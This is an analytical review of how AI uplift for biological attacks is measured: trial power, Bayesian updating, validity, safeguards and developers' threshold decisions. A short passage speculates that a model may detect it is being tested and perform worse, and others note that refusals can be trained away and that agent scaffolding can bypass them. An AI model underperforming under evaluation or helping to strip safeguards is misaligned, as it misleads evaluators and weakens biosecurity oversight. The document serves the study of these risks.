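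A quick way to check whether a trial rules out an uplift above a chosen limit is to see whether its confidence interval ends below that limit. The Active Site trial would pass with a limit of ten percentage points, because its interval ends at 6.9, but it would fail with a limit of five. In relative terms, it rules out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. But Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit, not to rule one out. Anyone who picks a limit now already knows which limits the trial would pass, so researchers should register the limit before they collect the data.

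Suppose researchers want to show that AI raises a 6.6% success rate by less than five percentage points. If AI adds nothing, they need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below five points. If it adds two points, they need about 960 per group, because the true effect is closer to the five-point limit.

Researchers disagree about how strict such tests should be. Kelly and colleagues set the significance threshold for novel claims that AI causes an effect at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Detecting the doubling would then require a sample of about 540 per group instead of 320. Their threshold guards against reporting effects that aren't there, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues want to avoid missing real ones. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that others will treat as established, and the looser one for deciding whether a model should be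 examined further.

Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed observation to significance tests. They argue that the context varies too much for such tests, and that regulators and designers don't currently face a single "go/no-go" decision that requires one clear answer. This argument works less well for a developer with a fixed threshold, such as Amazon, whose rule for material uplift gives a yes or a no. Any such rule will sometimes be wrong, whether or not the developer considers its error rates.

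### How far a null result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind about a claim. The new odds that the claim is true are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles novices' odds of success and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. If AI does double the odds, a trial with 36% power will give a null result 64% of the time. If AI makes no difference, the trial will give a null result 95% of the time, because a test at the 5% level has a 5% false positive rate. A null result therefore multiplies the odds that AI helps by 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, which lowers the probability from 50% to 40%.

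Three independent null results of this kind would leave a 23% probability that the effect exists. A single null result from a trial with 90% power would leave about 10%, and it would take about six of the weaker trials to match that. Six trials the size of Active Site's would have 918 participants in total, close to the roughly 880 that a single trial would need for 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds. So the total number of participants matters more than the number of trials.

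Treating all null results alike also wastes information. Nine finishers with AI and five without would have been a null result too, but it would have fitted a doubling much better than the actual result of four with AI and five without. With the actual numbers, the 50% falls to about 30% instead of 40%.

How much a null result should change someone's mind also depends on how confident they were beforehand and on the size of the effect in question. By the simpler calculation, someone who was 80% confident that AI helps would still be 73% confident after one null result. The trial had less than 20% power to detect AI multiplying the odds by 1.5, so someone who gave an effect of that size a 50% chance would still give it at least 46% after a null result. People who expected a modest benefit therefore had little reason to change their minds.

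### A blind spot that all the studies share

These calculations assume that every trial could have detected the effect if it existed. But all the trials might miss it for the same reason. For example, AI might mainly help trained biologists, or help people solve problems over many months, and short trials of novices would detect neither effect.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a real effect, if it exists, is one that none of the designs can detect. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it. The initial 50% probability of a real effect then splits into 40% for an effect that the trials could detect and 10% for a hidden one. Each null result makes a detectable effect less likely, but null results are equally common whether there is a hidden effect or no effect, so they can't distinguish the two. The odds between them stay at 10 to 50, and the probability of a real effect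 never falls below 10/60, or about 17%.

| Evidence | Probability of a real effect, no blind spot | Probability of a real effect, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| One null result, 36% power | 40% | 42% |
| Three null results, 36% power | 23% | 31% |
| One null result, 90% power | 10% | 22% |
| Ten null results, 90% power | Almost 0% | 17% |

After ten strong null results, an eleventh trial of the same kind would add almost no information. A null result from a trial with 90% power could reduce the 17% to about 2% if that trial tested the right unexplored area. But it is hard to know which area to test, because the earlier trials may have missed more than one.

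### False alarms and gains that don't carry over

A positive result can be much more informative than a null result from the same trial. If a trial has 36% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a significant benefit is about seven times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. A positive result would raise a 50% probability that the effect is real to 88%, whereas a null result would lower it only to 40%. These figures hold only if the researchers run a single test that they chose in advance.

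If researchers test twenty independent measures at the 5% level and AI has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even if a real effect were certain to show up on at least one measure, finding one or more significant results would raise the probability of a real effect from an assumed 50% to only 61%. In practice the measures are usually related, because a good plan tends to score well on several of them, and this makes at least one false alarm less likely.

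The Bonferroni correction would keep the overall error rate at 5% by lowering the significance threshold for each of the twenty measures to 0.25%. But a trial with 80% power to detect an effect on one measure would then have only about 41%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to report results with and without the correction.

Researchers have handled the problem differently. Hong and colleagues did not correct the results for the four tasks after pipetting, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. This is reasonable if readers treat each task as its own question. But if AI had no effect, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues analysed how participants worked, they used a method that is milder than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false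 alarms among the significant results.

Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping preliminary signals separate from confirmed findings. Researchers could do this by using a lenient test to find the measures that look worrying, then testing only those on new participants. A false alarm would have only a 5% chance of passing the second test, and a lenient first test is less likely than a strict one to miss a real effect.

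Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result on the main outcome, a relative uplift of about 2.6. If the true uplift was 1.4, such a result would have greatly overstated how much AI helped.

AI can improve plans without making attacks more likely to succeed, for instance if almost everyone fails at a later step. Suppose there is a 30% chance that better plans don't lead to more successful attacks. Then even conclusive proof that AI improves plans would raise the probability that it helps attackers in this way to at most 70%, and more planning trials couldn't raise it further.

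Forecasters seem to have made a similar allowance. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be only twice as likely if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift, though part of the difference presumably reflects risks that don't depend on novices.

### Ratios without a common meaning

Averaging the published results may not answer the question. The table lists six ratios, including three from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

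| Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 4.16 | Novices' odds of getting benchmark tasks right |
| 2.53 | Scores in a planning trial with Claude Opus 4 |
| 1.70 | Scores in a planning trial with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 1.97 | Biologists' scores on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1.42 | Modelled success rates of novices on a typical laboratory task |
| 0.79 | Shares of novices who completed three laboratory tasks |

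The ratios average 2.1, but that average doesn't estimate anything, because it mixes novices with experts and right answers with laboratory products. The last two ratios also come from the same trial, so the average counts the same participants twice.

Such ratios don't all measure the same thing, even though they have no units, which Vaccaro and colleagues see as an advantage. For example, the size of the gain represented by the odds ratio of 4.16 depends on the initial success rate. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 makes the success rate four times as high if it starts at 1% (rising from 1% to 4%), but only 1.6 times as high if it starts at 50% (rising from 50% to 81%).

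Graders' scores have a different problem, which is that the ratio between two scores depends on where the scale starts. If AI raises a plan from 3 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratio is 2. If the graders had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the plan would have gone from 2 to 5 and the ratio would be 2.5, even though the plans and the graders' opinions were the same. A ratio of success rates doesn't have this problem, because a rate of zero means no successes.

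Kelly and colleagues warn that policymakers can't combine findings from studies that use different definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis. When studies do match, combining them can rule out effects that the individual studies can't. Suppose someone repeated the Active Site trial with the same models, tasks and number of people, and again found a ratio of 0.79. Each trial's interval would reach 2.62, but the combined interval would run from about 0.34 to 1.85, which rules out a doubling. Researchers would miss this if they counted the two null results instead of combining the data.

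Studies that measure different things can still contribute to the same argument. A benchmark result might inform an estimate for choosing an approach, and a laboratory trial might inform one for carrying it out. Each estimate applies only to its own step, so the studies don't have to measure the same effect.

### Helping someone and helping no one

One sound trial can show that AI helps someone, if one group does better at one task with one model. Researchers can choose the people and the task where they expect the largest benefit. Showing that AI helps no one would require them to test every relevant group, task and model, and every way of using each model.

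A trial can correctly find that AI has no average effect even when AI helps some people succeed. If AI enables five people in a hundred to succeed who would otherwise have failed, and misleads five others into failing who would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate doesn't change. But someone concerned about attacks would care about the five who gained. Researchers can't identify those five, because they can't observe the same person attempting the task for the first time both with and without AI.

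Researchers can compare how much AI helps different types of people, but this takes much larger trials. Detecting a difference in uplift between two equally sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit in cell culture depended on previous experience with LLMs. But their estimate was so imprecise that more experienced users could have gained much less than the others or slightly more.

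A more realistic aim is a limited claim, such as that a particular model adds less than five percentage points to novices' success rate at a particular task. An equivalence test can support that. But even if nobody in a trial succeeds, a few people in the wider population may still be capable of the task. If none of the 77 participants with AI had finished, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%, which would mean nearly 400 successes among 10,000 similar people.

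## Whether results carry over to real attackers and newer models

Even a trial with enough participants measures only how particular volunteers perform particular tasks with particular models. How far the result applies to real attackers is a matter of judgment.

Researchers divide this judgement into types of validity. A study has *internal validity* if the difference between its groups comes from the AI. Secret chatbot use in the comparison group weakens it. *External validity* means the result also holds for other people, places and times. A result from students in Boston may not hold for a chemist who has spent two years planning an attack. *Construct validity* means researchers measure what they claim to measure. If graders give a high score to a thorough-looking plan that would fail, the score doesn't measure the ability to carry out an attack.

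*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used these categories to sort the problems raised in interviews with people who had run uplift studies. The 16 interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies mainly concerned biology or biological risk, and seven tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

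One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on others. Attackers can choose the route where AI helps them most, so a trial of any other route will probably underestimate how much AI can help them.

### Volunteers in place of attackers

Volunteers differ from attackers in motive, patience and resources. James Zhang (2026) argues in a master's project, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, that researchers should describe the attacker before a trial begins, much as they register an analysis plan. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

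The participants in the Active Site trial resembled a rather unusual attacker in these attributes. They were beginners working alone to a deadline, but in a professional laboratory with free materials. A lone novice would probably have more time and a much worse laboratory. A group that could afford a professional laboratory could probably also find someone with training.

Motive isn't among the six attributes, and it is hard to reproduce in a study. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Gupta and colleagues handed out attacker profiles that supplied an aim and a budget but not years of patience. Determined attackers would probably succeed more often than volunteers, with or without AI, but it is unknown whether studies of volunteers overstate or understate uplift. AI might help determined attackers less, because they could find the same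 information in a textbook, or more, because they would keep questioning the chatbot after a volunteer gave up. Someone who fears arrest might also avoid a chatbot whose provider keeps records.

### Trained people or novices

Most of the larger trials tested novices, and some people think this is the wrong priority. Trained people know what to ask and can reject bad answers, so they should benefit from a better model first. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the risk late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, and US investigators concluded that a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

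The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 200,000 trained biologists and 200 million other adults, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers is then 0.2 biologists and 200 others. If AI raises the biologists' chance of success from 20% to 40%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.04. Raising the others' chance from 0.01% to 0.03% would add the same number.

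Under the sample-size formula used for the Active Site trial, detecting the biologists' gain would take about 80 people per group, while detecting the equally important gain among the others would take almost 80,000. So the reply may be right, but no trial of novices could confirm it. The reply also assumes that untrained people are as willing to attack as biologists and that their chance of success is as high as 0.01%. If nearly all of them would fail at some step, their chance could be much lower.

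The two positions are compatible, since AI could help experts first and novices could still matter more later. But there is little evidence about who gains more. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial suggested that experts do and RAND's cyber trial suggested that novices do, but neither established a difference.

Potential attackers include more than novices and experts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions, and experts in neighbouring fields might use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. The review predicts that states will gain less in relative terms because they can already do a lot, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. These predictions are plausible, but they are not based on measurements of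 how much each group gains.

Researchers have tested experts mainly on written tasks. The early studies compared in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no significant effect from AI, while Anthropic's later trials found larger gains. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls such expert trials the most risk-relevant of the tests it compares, but notes that nobody has standardised them.

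No public controlled trial seems to have tested AI's effect on trained biologists in the laboratory, so the evidence there consists of demonstrations. For example, junior researchers completed gene-editing experiments with the help of an AI system called CRISPR-GPT, but there was no comparison group to show how they would have done without it. There also seems to be no public trial of an expert team using AI for months. A null result among novices sets no upper limit on uplift for trained biologists or expert teams, and results from novices could either overstate or understate that uplift.

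### A comparison group that already has AI

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects far more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials. People in a drug trial can rarely get the drug unless researchers give it to them, but people told not to use AI can do so by opening a website. Such cheating makes the groups more alike, so if AI helps, the trial will underestimate the benefit.

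If AI doubles a success rate from 10% to 20% and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate rises to 12.5% and the measured ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 1.6. The four people in the Active Site trial's internet group who admitted to using AI did so in at most a quarter of the sessions. Cheating on that scale would lower a ratio of 2 to no less than 1.9. Zhang and colleagues recorded every use of the chatbots on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Because they found a large benefit, any cheating would probably mean the true benefit was larger.

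Participants who are blocked from using chatbots can still read AI-generated text that other people have posted online. As more of this text accumulates, "the internet without AI" becomes harder to provide and less like anything a real attacker would use. Access to this text also makes the measured uplift smaller, even if AI as a whole helps attackers just as much as before.

Some developers now use another AI model as the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, so the trial had no group working without AI.

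Seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one plan scoring 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows what the person who scored 56 would have achieved without AI. The trial was also very small. If one Beam user in ten could produce a plan that good, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the ten Beam users in the trial did.

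The trial was better suited to the narrower question of whether Beam gives attackers more help than a model they can already download, which is relevant to deciding whether to release Beam. But a long series of such comparisons can hide a large change, which one of the practitioners called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten successive models raises the success rate by 10% over its predecessor, every release looks nearly harmless, yet the last model makes success 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start.

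### Users who are still learning

People's skill with AI varies, and it is probably growing. A practitioner at an AI company said that someone who had never used a chatbot might get little from one at first but succeed after six months of practice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, although everyone had received the same training.

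A trial measures what today's users can do, but a model may remain available for years, so the trial will underestimate the model's later effect if users keep improving. Users have room to improve, since models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. However, heavier users weren't clearly more successful in the Active Site trial, so more practice with chatbots may not be enough. Trials can also overestimate the effect, because researchers choose strong models and train participants to use them, which an attacker may not bother to do.

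Participants also know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may persist longer. Drug trials try to remove the effect of such expectations, but here part of it belongs in the estimate because real attackers would also know they were using AI. Expecting AI to help might also persuade more people to attempt an attack, which a trial can't measure because its participants have already agreed to take part.

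### Models that change during and after a trial

Participants in the Active Site trial got new models as soon as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models, and participants could use GPT-5 in only the last 12 sessions. If GPT-5 was better than the models before it, the result understates how much GPT-5 would have helped over the full eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues also added Claude Opus 4 to their study, but this probably mattered less because only 11% of participants used it.

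Some changes are harder to notice because the model keeps the same name. A practitioner designing a cyber study found that a model had started refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. Extra refusals lower the measured uplift, while other unannounced updates could raise it. Researchers who don't know what changed can't tell which way the result has moved.

Publication adds to the delay. Romero-Severson and colleagues reported their laboratory pilot with ChatGPT o1 about a year after the model's release. The Active Site results came out about six months after the trial ended. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new participants.

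Models have improved on tests of relevant knowledge. In the 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone averaged 41% on the HPCT, SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens. By November 2026, all 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on a newer version of the test. Changes to the questions and differences in how often models refused to answer could explain part of the increase. Even so, old trials probably underestimate how much current models could help. Nobody can convert a gain on the HPCT into a success rate in the laboratory.

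A newer model may also detect that it is being tested and perform worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests this as a possible reason why Claude Opus 4.6 did less well in an uplift trial than expected from the trend. This explanation is speculative, but such behaviour would make uplift look smaller than it is. It seems more likely in a planning trial, where volunteers openly ask for help with an attack, than in a laboratory trial, where they ask about practical problems such as dying cells.

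### Safeguards on or off

A trial with the safeguards off measures how much a model could help if the safeguards failed or someone removed them. A trial with the safeguards on measures how much the released product helps. The first overestimates the help available to attackers who can't get past the safeguards, and the second underestimates it for those who can, or who switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

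A trial can measure both how much a model's knowledge helps people and how much its refusals reduce that help. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that answered dangerous questions without refusing. If the three groups had scored, say, 20%, 24% and 32%, the model's knowledge would have added 12 points and its refusals would have removed 8 of them. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 trial could not separate the effect of refusals from that of expertise.

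"Safeguards on" can also mean several things, because a request may pass through more than one layer of protection. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the refusals of the company that provides a model from the interventions of a filter that someone else adds:

*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

Here *P* is 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't. *D* is 1 if the added filter intervenes in a request that reaches it, and *I* is 1 if either layer intervenes.

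Mahato measured how much more often the safeguards intervened in potentially dangerous requests than in harmless ones on the same topic. Two of six combinations of model and filter met the study's criteria, and both used Claude Opus. The provider's refusals alone produced a difference of 55.3 percentage points. Adding one filter reduced this by 4.3 points, and adding the other left it unchanged. Anyone who looked only at the final answers would have wrongly attributed the difference to the filters.

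Safeguards also differ greatly between providers. In Mahato's first set of tests, the providers' own safeguards refused 33% of the legitimate biology questions put to Claude Opus 4.8 and none of those put to Gemini 3.5. A trial run with one company's safeguards on may therefore be weak evidence about another company's model.

Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results and in how often safeguards intervene, so despite its title, the paper doesn't measure how much AI helps people. None of the automated graders Mahato tested could reliably judge how much hazardous information remained in an answer. A lower rate of dangerous answers on such a benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence that attackers would achieve less.

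The distinction matters most for open-weight models because users can train away their refusals, as James Zhang notes. Beam and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on the HPCT (61% and 60%) and on text questions from the VCT (52% and 50.5%). But Beam refused about 65% of the high-risk requests in a separate biology benchmark, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. If the lower scores of Beam's users in the planning trial weren't due to chance, they may reflect Beam's refusals rather than gaps in its knowledge. In that case, an attacker who removed the refusals could get more help than the trial suggests.

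### Agents, design tools and automated laboratories

Most uplift trials have tested chatbots, and other evaluations also omit some uses of AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) did not evaluate autonomous biological research or LLMs connected to biological tools because no standard benchmarks existed, but it warned that these could provide a different kind of uplift. Leaving them out probably makes AI's overall effect look smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

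Agents may already be able to do computer-based work with little help from their users. Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 17% on a DNA design task without AI and 78% with chatbots. Eleven of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested as agents scored at least 82% on a version of this task, with no human help. Chatbot trials could therefore underestimate what a novice could do by giving an agent the whole task. A model's safeguards may also be less effective when it runs as an agent, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the software around an agent can enable assistance that the underlying model would restrict.

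Biological design tools may matter more to skilled people than to novices, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests. Scientists have used such tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. A trial of novices using chatbots provides almost no evidence about how close skilled users of design tools are to designing one.

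Automated laboratories could take over some of the manual work that stopped novices in the Active Site trial. The same review describes BioMARS, a robotic system directed by AI agents that grew cells about as successfully as people working by hand. The trial would probably underestimate how likely someone with access to such a system is to succeed, though people with that access may already have trained colleagues. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate or as a prediction of the effect of LLMs connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

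## How developers and governments decide on incomplete evidence

AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, as Righetti notes in the lessons article for METR. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company therefore has to decide what to do with a model before the best evidence about it exists.

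Developers and governments need a *threshold*, the ability that would be dangerous enough to act on. They also need a *burden of proof*, a rule for who has to show what, and how convincingly. This rule determines what happens while nobody knows whether a model has reached the threshold.

Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a new model would seriously help attackers. The costs in the table are invented and use an arbitrary scale. The costs for a dangerous model are averages that include the likely case in which nobody attacks.

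| Decision | Cost if the model isn't dangerous (80%) | Cost if it is (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with stronger safeguards | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Release without them | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If the company needs stronger safeguards only once someone has shown that the model is probably dangerous, a 20% chance that it is dangerous isn't enough to require them. The same evidence would require them if the company could avoid them only by showing that the chance is below 5%.

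With these costs, safeguards are the cheaper choice whenever the chance of danger is above 12.5%. If an unprotected dangerous model cost 50 instead of 100, and safeguards still prevented 80% of the harm, the threshold would rise to 25%, and the same evidence would no longer justify safeguards. So people who disagree about the burden of proof may really disagree about costs, which uplift trials don't measure.

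### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

In 2025 Anthropic took on the burden of showing that its models did not need stronger protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, required these protections if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without establishing that the model needed them. The company "could not rule out" the need because Opus 4 had done much better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

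Anthropic's evidence included its planning trial of Opus 4, which was too small to prove that the model was dangerous. But such a small trial also can't show that a model is far below a threshold, so under Anthropic's rule the trial's imprecision was a reason for more protection.

The ASL-3 protections were fairly narrow. Software checked requests and answers in real time and blocked extended help with CBRN weapons, but Anthropic didn't design it to withhold single, commonly available facts. The company put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

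Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT Agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, but it correctly answered four of ten very hard SecureBio questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could delay even semi-experienced people by months.

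OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This is a good answer to the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model looks harmless compared with the last. But the argument doesn't show which model crosses the threshold, and almost any improvement would have been enough for the High rating.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave nearly the same reasons for rating GPT-5's reasoning model High that August. It was more definite about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model specialised in biology, saying that the model's evaluations had met the threshold for High, but it called GPT-6 Astra's rating a precaution.

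### Two thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches *CB-2* if it can replace the rare, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, as having CB-1 capabilities but concludes that it doesn't reach CB-2.

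A developer may treat a model as passing a capability threshold without having found that it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1. The company placed Opus 5.5 in that category because it was broadly as capable as earlier models already treated as CB-1. This decision continues the earlier precaution and doesn't show that people with basic training can make a weapon with the model's help.

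For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who probed Opus 5.5. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users from other fields missed. Mythos 5.1 had similar weaknesses. Experts rated that model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

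Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

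CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this result deserves some weight. But only five teams took part, none worked without the model, the specialists weren't necessarily world leaders, and the task was defensive.

Anthropic seems to have handled doubt differently for the two thresholds. When it was unsure whether models had reached CB-1, it acted as if they had. It did not do this for CB-2, even though in June it had called its ruling on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had applied its 2025 rule strictly to CB-2, it might have had to treat these models as having reached that threshold too.

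This difference matters less in practice because Anthropic restricts Opus 5.5's help with sensitive biological research anyway. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, the company's revised policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on judging the overall risk.

Anthropic has since made the same two decisions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because they are less capable than models it had already judged to be below CB-2. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks. Comparing weaker models with stronger ones saves effort, but if Anthropic misjudged a leading model, it could repeat the error for the models it compares with that one.

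### Is the evidence too thin, or would proof come too late?

Critics think developers and governments have acted before the science supported it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and twelve co-authors, reviewed the public research in December 2024 and concluded that it didn't support the popular concerns. It found no study that connected better access to information with the later steps of an attack, and described the existing studies as often speculative or limited in their methods. It recommends research on the whole chain from getting information to carrying out an attack, and more attention to models built for biology.

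The missing link is the critics' strongest point. Developers still rely mainly on benchmarks, planning exercises and expert opinion, and the largest public laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. But Peppin and colleagues go further and conclude that current models pose no immediate risk. The studies they reviewed were too small to rule out moderate uplift, and the models in those studies are now long out of date. Peppin and colleagues also say that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

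They also quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a fair standard for the claim that chatbots will soon let ordinary people start pandemics, but less fair for the claim that there is only a 20% chance that a model would seriously help attackers. In the invented example, that chance was enough to justify safeguards.

Restrictions also burden legitimate biology, because the knowledge that could help an attacker can also help someone developing a vaccine. Anthropic admits that its safeguards may block some harmless questions. The wider restrictions on Opus 5.5 limit useful research as well as dangerous work, so this objection is stronger against them than against a narrow block on weapons projects.

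Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, so that its safeguards hinder their research less. But vetting is difficult. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people might have used its models to support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent to study them. Anthropic said that state actors of concern routinely get around its access controls, and that it is hard to determine what such researchers intend. It did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was making an attack imminent.

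Defenders of early action reply that safeguards take time to build. Righetti estimates that recent software for blocking CBRN requests took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building them only after a trial finds a danger must either delay the model's release or leave it poorly protected in the meantime. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, takes a similar view in *Risky Business*, praising OpenAI for acting on ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence.

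Righetti separates when to start developing safeguards from when to use them. The case for developing them early is very strong, because this takes engineering time but doesn't prevent anyone from doing research. Using them early is harder to justify because it hinders some research, though it also lets developers find and fix unnecessary refusals.

The argument from irreversible harm depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, so Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Published weights can't be recalled, so waiting for proof of danger is much riskier with open-weight models. But irreversibility alone can't determine whether to release a model, because any release might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe and someone still has to judge how likely that is.

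Expert opinion doesn't resolve the dispute about timing either. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. This figure combines present and near-future risk, so it doesn't show how many thought safeguards were already necessary.

### Developers as their own examiners

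Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. A company that evaluates its own model sets the threshold, chooses the tests, decides whether the model has passed and earns money from the release. But the alternative has often been no human trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one, though it omitted OpenAI's 2024 trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

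Playing down a danger makes it easier for a developer to release a model, but exaggerating it can advertise the model's power or encourage rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. The precautionary rulings at least imposed costs on the companies that made them. A ruling that a model falls below a threshold usually saves the developer money, so it deserves more outside scrutiny. Critics can have conflicts of interest too, and some of Peppin's co-authors worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI.

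Hiring outsiders helps only partly. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. This reduces the risk that employees would favour their own product, but Anthropic still commissioned the work. The pool of contractors is small. Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four planning studies that Peppin and colleagues compared. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later helped build one of the automated tests that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1. Studies that look independent may therefore share assumptions about what an attacker needs.

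A developer can also change its threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and outsiders had no vote on it. The new wording is more precise but also seems harder for a model to meet.

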